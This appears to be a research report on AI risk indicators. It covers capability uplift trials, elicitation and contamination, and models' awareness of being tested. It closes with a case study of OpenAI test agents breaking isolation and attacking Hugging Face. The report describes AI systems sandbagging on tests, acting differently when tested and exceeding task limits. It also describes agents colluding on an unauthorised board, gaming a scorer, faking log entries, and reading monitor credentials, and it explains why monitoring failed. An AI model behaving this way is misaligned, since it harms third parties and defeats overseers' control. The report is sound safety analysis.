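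In its original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that this version added that the company had already missed such an acceleration and "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

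The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. Anthropic's policy allows for this, since the company can meet the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling.

The word "expect" could make the threshold a leading indicator, because measuring a speed-up can take months. Suppose research doubles in pace on 1 January. The resulting models come out in May, July and September, and the company needs all three to distinguish a doubling from ordinary variation. By the time it confirms the doubling in September, it has made 16 months of normal progress in eight months. OpenAI's framework likewise labels the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the sustained fivefold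 speed-up a lagging one.

Anthropic's threshold is therefore a lagging indicator if the company waits for observed results, and a leading one only if its forecasts are good. Outsiders cannot yet judge those forecasts, because the filing does not specify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or the timing. A forecast also gives a company more freedom than a test score, since the company can adjust its assumptions to reach the answer it prefers.

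In this case Anthropic used that freedom to declare the threshold met. Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither, possibly because of the share sale. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so a company selling shares has an incentive to disclose early, whereas the banks' capital rules rewarded low estimates. A claim that AI is speeding up its own development may also attract investors, so the disclosure did not necessarily hurt the company.

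The consequences are modest so far. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy for this situation includes an "eyes on everything" plan to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and further risk reports with outside review. The filing did not announce a pause, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry in September to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

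METR, an outside group, has seen Anthropic's predictions for a future model but could not publish them. If Anthropic later let METR compare them with the model's actual results, the public could learn how accurate the predictions were without seeing the confidential data behind them.

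## Experiments: whether capability tests track real danger, and how scores are distorted

Capability thresholds are useful only if a model's test score rises and falls with the harm it could help to cause. Experiments can check this assumption, which can fail in two ways. A model may do well on an exam but be little use to a beginner in a laboratory, so a red reading is a false alarm. Or it may do badly because the testers did not get its best work out of it, so a green reading is little evidence that the model is safe.

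Researchers can't run these experiments with real weapons, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. They compare people who have AI help with people who don't, and call the difference in performance "uplift".

### Biology: the exam and the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

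The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Three core tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

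Models of the same generation appeared far more helpful on written questions than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions, with and without AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices with AI scored higher than experts, who averaged 22.2% using the internet. The table compares results from two of these question sets with the laboratory results.

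| Novices' results | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Laboratory: growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The exam figures also have weaknesses. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between having AI and not having it. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. Even so, a developer who looked only at the question sets would have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

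So did most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

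### What the laboratory trial can and cannot rule out

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI users being a quarter as likely to finish as the others to being 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

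The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Four of the 77 novices with these models succeeded, so the true rate for such novices is unlikely to be above about 13%, which rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

Measures of partial progress suggest that AI helped somewhat. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated a typical gain of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

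One explanation for the gap between exam scores and laboratory results is that exam questions are written by experts, who know which facts matter and use the right terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping them.

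Poor manual skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a research institute, reanalysed the participants' chats and notebooks. The reanalysis covered the task of assembling DNA, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection. Choosing the pieces requires no lab work, so a model should be good at it.

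The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they had requested. But many of them used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. So 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group. People who planned well may also have been more skilled at lab work, so giving everyone correct advice might not have produced the same rate.

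Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and SecureBio's researchers helped to create the virology test, so they have some stake in whether such tests matter. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

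The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported larger effects on a narrower task. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is compatible with the Massachusetts trial, since AI may help people write a plan much more than it helps them carry one out.

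### From laboratory skill to the chance of an outbreak

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only a skill, and a developer needs to know how that skill affects the risk. Campos and colleagues' scheme for AI risk indicators depends on this link, and they proposed asking experts to estimate it. Parry and colleagues did something similar when they asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

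The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. By this estimate, a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubles the risk of an outbreak. The forecasters may be wrong, as most of them were about the trial, but a developer could use an estimate like this to set a threshold, which it cannot do with an exam score alone.

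Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check what scores on the quicker question sets mean. Developers would have to build safeguards before the results arrived, and could tighten them afterwards. That works for a model a company runs on its own computers, but the company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

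The other approach is to make the quick tests more like real work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. According to the paper, older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. The new tasks could narrow the gap between quick tests and laboratory work, though OpenAI would still need a trial with people to measure how much.

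### Cyber: puzzles and simulated networks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study AISI commissioned from RAND, reports a similar trial for hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half of them with access to AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

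Refusals probably reduced the effect of AI in the hacking trial. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The models in the Massachusetts laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so that trial is closer to measuring what a model could contribute with some of its protection removed. The hacking trial is closer to measuring the help a casual attacker would get from a released model.

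In cyber, however, a model can also act without a person, by typing commands, reading the results and trying again, whereas in biology a person still has to do the lab work. A trial that measures how much a model helps human hackers can therefore find little uplift even when the model is dangerous on its own.

Testers usually measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of these and other tests. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DIGIT, a news site, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

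A real intruder has to chain many steps together, remember what worked and recover from mistakes, whereas a puzzle has a known solution and usually one flaw to find. AISI therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, including one in which an attack on a company takes 32 steps. In March 2026, it reported that with the same computing budget, GPT-4o (from 2024) had completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (from February 2026) 9.8.

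The gap soon narrowed. In April 2026 AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles. Mythos was also the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A developer who had dismissed puzzle scores in 2025 because models could not yet carry out the steps in sequence would have had only a few months' warning.

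The ranges were still easier than a well-run network, because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. But evidence from outside the tests suggests that the ability is real. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and it also helps defenders. Still, cyber scores seem to track real ability more closely than biology scores do, probably because the tests use the same kind of software as real targets.

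### What a low score can hide

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions a tester should record along with a score, including the model's tools, its settings, the wording of its instructions and its computing budget. The score depends on both the model and this set-up, so a better set-up can raise it without any change to the model.

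Elicitation can have a very large effect on scores. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level, Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 29% in 2024. A second group reached 72%. By the end of the year, Palisade Research had reached 95% with simple methods: better instructions, ordinary hacking tools and several attempts at each puzzle. The groups used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the rise. Still, a threshold of 80% would have looked remote in the first study, and the last result exceeded it.

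A larger computing budget can raise a model's score even when the method stays the same. In AISI's simulated networks, letting a model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million raised the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. An attacker can increase the budget by spending more money, without any special skill.

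Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If a developer tests a model on a dangerous task ten times and it fails every time, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who also tried ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

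A developer can allow for weak elicitation by lowering its threshold. In the earlier tripwire example, the limit was 58% because the test could read 4 points too low. If the test could read 20 points too low, the limit would be 42%. But nobody knows the size of the error until someone finds a better elicitation method.

Novices are also poor at drawing out what a model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. In the Massachusetts trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. People would gain more from the same models as they got better at using them. Uplift measured in beginners is therefore closer to a typical result than to the worst case, which safety thresholds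 are meant to address.

These problems matter most when a developer uses a test to rule out a dangerous capability. In biology, tests could do this only until models outscored experts on most question sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Tripwires are meant to err on the early side, and the laboratory trial with models from the same period suggests that many of these precautions did come early.

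### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Ruling out danger from misalignment is harder still. Anthropic tried to do so in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). A main step in the report's argument is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use for harm without being noticed. The report also argues that Anthropic's alignment tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

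METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

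That doubt affects how strongly the finding of low risk counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment would give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 20% should lower it only to about 17% after a "low" result. If the assessment would give a "low" result only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result should lower that chance to under 3%.

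The conclusion also depends heavily on capability tests. If a model can do more than its scores suggest, the main reason for agreeing with Anthropic becomes weaker. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

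### Leaked answers

A test stops measuring ability if the model has already seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet and people post test questions there.

In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured the effect of contamination by writing new arithmetic problems to match a well-known set. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the most capable models showed little or no drop. Contamination can also happen during a test if the model can search the web. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 came across leaked answers to 9 of 1,266 questions in a test of web research. On two more questions, the model identified the test, then found and decoded the answer key.

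Eleven answers out of 1,266 hardly change a score. The risk of distortion is greater for the small sets of difficult tasks that developers use near a threshold. OpenAI wrote its fresh test for Astra because of this concern. People can cheat in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one public question set early because some participants had found the questions online.

Contamination raises scores, so in tests for dangerous abilities it causes false alarms rather than missed dangers. But a developer who has seen several inflated scores may begin to dismiss accurate high scores too, as Société Générale's staff dismissed alerts as recording errors.

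### Models that recognise a test

A model can often tell from the wording or setting that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people in the study.

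Models also mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of one set of automated safety tests. It may have recognised other tests without mentioning it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

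When a model recognises that it is being tested, tests of behaviour become less reliable than tests of ability. A model that knows it is taking a chemistry exam may simply answer the questions. But good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence that the model would follow a rule elsewhere when it had the chance to break it. Similarly, a trader who stays within limits on the day of an announced audit may not do so on other days.

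A disagreement over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag puzzle with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the puzzle and took actions that affected real people or organisations. When AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

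The lower attack rate could come from better training or from better recognition of tests, and the rate alone can't show which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. A belief that the target was fake does not fully explain Mythos 5's attacks. In the replays, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce them.

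### Scoring low on purpose

A model may score below its ability if it recognises a test and has a reason to do badly. Researchers call this sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, demonstrated it in December 2024 with arithmetic questions. In one version of the test, the model could read in a document that the developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had read that document.

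The experimenters had supplied the reason, so this shows that a model could do it but not how often models do it in ordinary tests, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The reason was plausible, though, because under a frontier safety framework a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions on the model, and the frameworks are public documents that may be in its training data.

AISI and its collaborators tested ways to catch sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their ability, and a second team tried to pick them out from honest models but could not do so reliably. Training a model briefly on correct answers worked better, and even a single correct example could restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding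 its ability.

That may not matter much for setting safeguards. A developer needs to know how dangerous a model could be, and the score after extra training is a better guide to this than the score before it, whatever the reason for the difference. But the method needs correct examples, and the developer may have none for a task that no person can yet do, such as a new kind of attack.

### Who is doing the gaming

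When banks understated their risk, the people who chose the model or the assumptions gained from the lower figure. AI developers have similar opportunities. A company that wants to release a model can test it with few attempts, a small budget and poor tools, then truthfully report that the model failed. The company has the opposite incentive on tests of useful skills, where a high score attracts customers. In cyber and biology, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, which makes it harder to claim great skill in one document and little danger in another.

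No study appears to have compared developers' own danger scores with outsiders' scores for the same models, as economists did with different banks' estimates for the same borrower. There is therefore little evidence on whether developers understate their scores. Outside testing is the obvious way to check, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

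Outside testing does less to address distortion by the model itself. Unlike a bank's risk formula, which can be wrong but doesn't react to being checked, an AI model may change its behavior when tested. An honest developer and an independent tester could then run the same test and get the same misleading result. The model would be like Jérôme Kerviel, who knew how his bank's controls worked and altered the information they checked, and the developer would be like the bank's managers, who reported figures they believed.

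Unlike those managers, the developer can copy the model, test the copies in thousands of slightly different situations, examine their internal workings and retrain them to see what changes. Société Générale could do none of this with Kerviel. But people can't read thousands of transcripts, and the Singapore Consensus notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests. If the grading model shares the tested model's weaknesses, both can make the same mistakes, and the people reading the score may have no easy way to tell.

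## Case report: the warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools to carry out a task. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on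 an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The case is a useful test of risk indicators because both capability and behavioural indicators had moved beforehand, and the main dates are public.

### What the capability ratings forecast

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and warned that upcoming models could rate High for cybersecurity. At that pace, models would have solved every challenge within about six weeks, and the score would then have been no use as a warning. The first High rating came in February 2026, five months before the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, was also rated High.

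The warnings were a good forecast of ability. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had expected leading models to be able to carry out such an attack, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. Barry published this after the attack, but the benchmark results came before it. They included tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over undefended simulated company networks, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Unlike those networks, Hugging Face had defences, so the tests did not show everything the models could do.

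The ratings did little to prevent the attack, because most of the safeguards for a High model applied only to its release. Even a correct High rating could therefore place few restrictions on an internal test. For ExploitGym, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the other model, an unreleased research model for which OpenAI has published no capability rating. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called this model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report describes the two as comparable in scale and says OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both models would probably have fallen on the same side of a threshold based on computing power.

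OpenAI underestimated what the research model could do in practice. It had designed the test's isolation around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents got past that isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. Before the incident, it had concentrated this monitoring on major training runs and on models in use inside the company, which it considered the highest risks.

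The capability ratings also left out what many agents could do together, which mattered in July. ExploitGym is meant to score each agent alone, but METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it ran for a long time.

The other question was whether the agents would attack a real company without being told to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its assigned target. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

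The test could even have given a falsely high score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators think many tasks are impossible. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check their method, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. If they had just submitted their answers, OpenAI might have recorded a perfect score for hacking ability the agents had not shown.

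A developer could use impossible tasks as a behavioural indicator, since a correct answer to one is a sign of cheating. In this case, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. But the indicator would change only when an agent submitted its answer, and many of these agents ran for days.

### Three warnings in six weeks

OpenAI had three direct warnings about the agents' behaviour before the intrusion. The table shows the lead time from each warning to 11 July, when the intrusion began. The dates come from OpenAI, and METR did not check them because its investigation excluded the company's safeguards and response.

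| Date in 2026 | What happened | Lead time | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 days | Route to leaders |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 days | Interpretation, and possibly authority to stop |
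| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage. Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and made partial fixes | 6 days | Interpretation and route to leaders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed testing | 4 days | Conditions for restarting |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None | Detection |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff began to stop the runs | 8 days late | Detection, which came too late |

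The 46-day figure depends on which event counts as the incident. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research also used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on the site. This was also an incident, though a much smaller one, because the agents were acting on a real system without permission. OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion. The May sighting was therefore a leading indicator of the July intrusion, but it did not come before the first misuse of outside accounts.

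The team had seen a weakness in the environment where the research model would later train. The sighting could not have been a warning about that model in particular, because its training had not yet begun. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training to 11 June, based on a talk by OpenAI. Acting on the sighting could have been unusually beneficial, because the model trained while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour and probably reinforced it.

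On 27 June, OpenAI detected the activity and its staff correctly identified the source. They also found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but wrongly thought that this did not require stopping the run. An innocent explanation would have been easy to accept, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run on their own authority. It has since promised clearer rules on who can do so, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear.

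On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the service. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. Other staff had seen the board in May and June, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. They therefore treated the event as a software flaw to repair and did not investigate why agents on separate tasks were helping one another to exploit it.

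The fixes soon failed. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight. A small, closely monitored trial might have revealed the failure before it did much harm, but OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in several large experiments.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the technical report, calls the failure to pass on what staff had seen "by far the biggest and most alarming" of the company's failures. The bank cases support this emphasis. Société Générale's staff closed alerts when a discrepancy disappeared, much as OpenAI resumed testing once the service was working again. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, the warnings reached people with the authority to act, who chose to negotiate.

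### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July came from the security tool, which had detected agents using login credentials in unusual ways. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and the alert did not concern Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some of them.

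The critical commentary is probably too pessimistic in suggesting that OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI would then have depended on the victim to discover the attack. OpenAI's monitoring was at best a lagging indicator of the harm to Hugging Face.

Even after the successful alert at 12:03 UTC, staff did not begin to stop the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but an agent that did so could have manipulated the indicator directly.

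### What the warnings were worth at the time

OpenAI criticised its own response more strongly in its summary of the incident than in the technical report published the same day. It wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the report that they "could have". "Should" implies that staff had enough evidence at the time to act differently, whereas "could" means only that a warning was available.

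To choose between them, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received that led to nothing serious. OpenAI has not published that number, so nobody outside the company can compute the precision of these warnings. If there were ten other alerts, the precision would be 3 out of 13, or 23%, and if there were 300, it would be about 1%. The three warnings also preceded a single incident, so they are weaker evidence than warnings of three separate incidents would be. The hit rate is also uncertain, because one flagged incident out of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 5%.

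There were probably many earlier breaches that did no harm. The Decoder cites a *Time* report in which an unnamed OpenAI employee said that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to fix the weaknesses. It also cites a Reuters report that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. If escapes were common and had done little damage, the advice on 27 June was more understandable. Staff would also have become used to breaches, which is a form of threshold drift.

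Stopping the run could have been worthwhile even if the precision was low. Suppose that pausing the ExploitGym tests for a day would have set OpenAI back as much as one day of its later two-week training pause, and would have prevented that pause. Then stopping was worthwhile if the chance of such an outcome was above 1 in 14, or about 7%. The intrusion did not cause all of the training delay, because OpenAI also slowed its training over Astra, the model it later designated Critical. But the calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, and pausing a single test for a day was probably much less disruptive than a day without training.

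But a pause helps only if staff use it to find the cause. OpenAI's break in testing from 5 to 7 July did not prevent the attack.

OpenAI also had evidence of a worsening trend that it had not yet measured. When it later reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, had also risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, so a simple count of unauthorised messages would not have triggered a warning.

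### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims, based on experiments it ran after the incident, that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. In those experiments, models working under the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers compromised systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. A reviewing model, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

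These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in a new incident. OpenAI used what it learned from the intrusion to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, then tested them on the same intrusion, which tends to exaggerate the hit rate. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

Some of the safeguards were also unsuitable for the test, because a classifier that blocks hacking would have prevented OpenAI from measuring hacking ability. A monitor that only reads what agents do and alerts staff would not have affected the scores, so OpenAI's failure to run one is harder to defend than its decision to switch off the classifiers.

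Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have revealed their plans in July, because they discussed them openly, but future agents may be less open. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests. The deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people or disguise their reasoning.

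OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors use. But METR found the faked entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true only if the monitors use a different record or OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that it could not rule out misleading analysis by a model that had taken part in the attack.

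Better detection alone might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's new monitor would have given more than a day's warning, but staff had already received warnings 46, 14 and 6 days ahead. Another alert would have helped only if someone had recognised its importance and stopped the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is therefore a new escalation trigger. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

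This reverses what happened on 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. On 19 July, with half an hour allowed to send the page and another half hour to assess it, the rule would have required staff to pause the runs by 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

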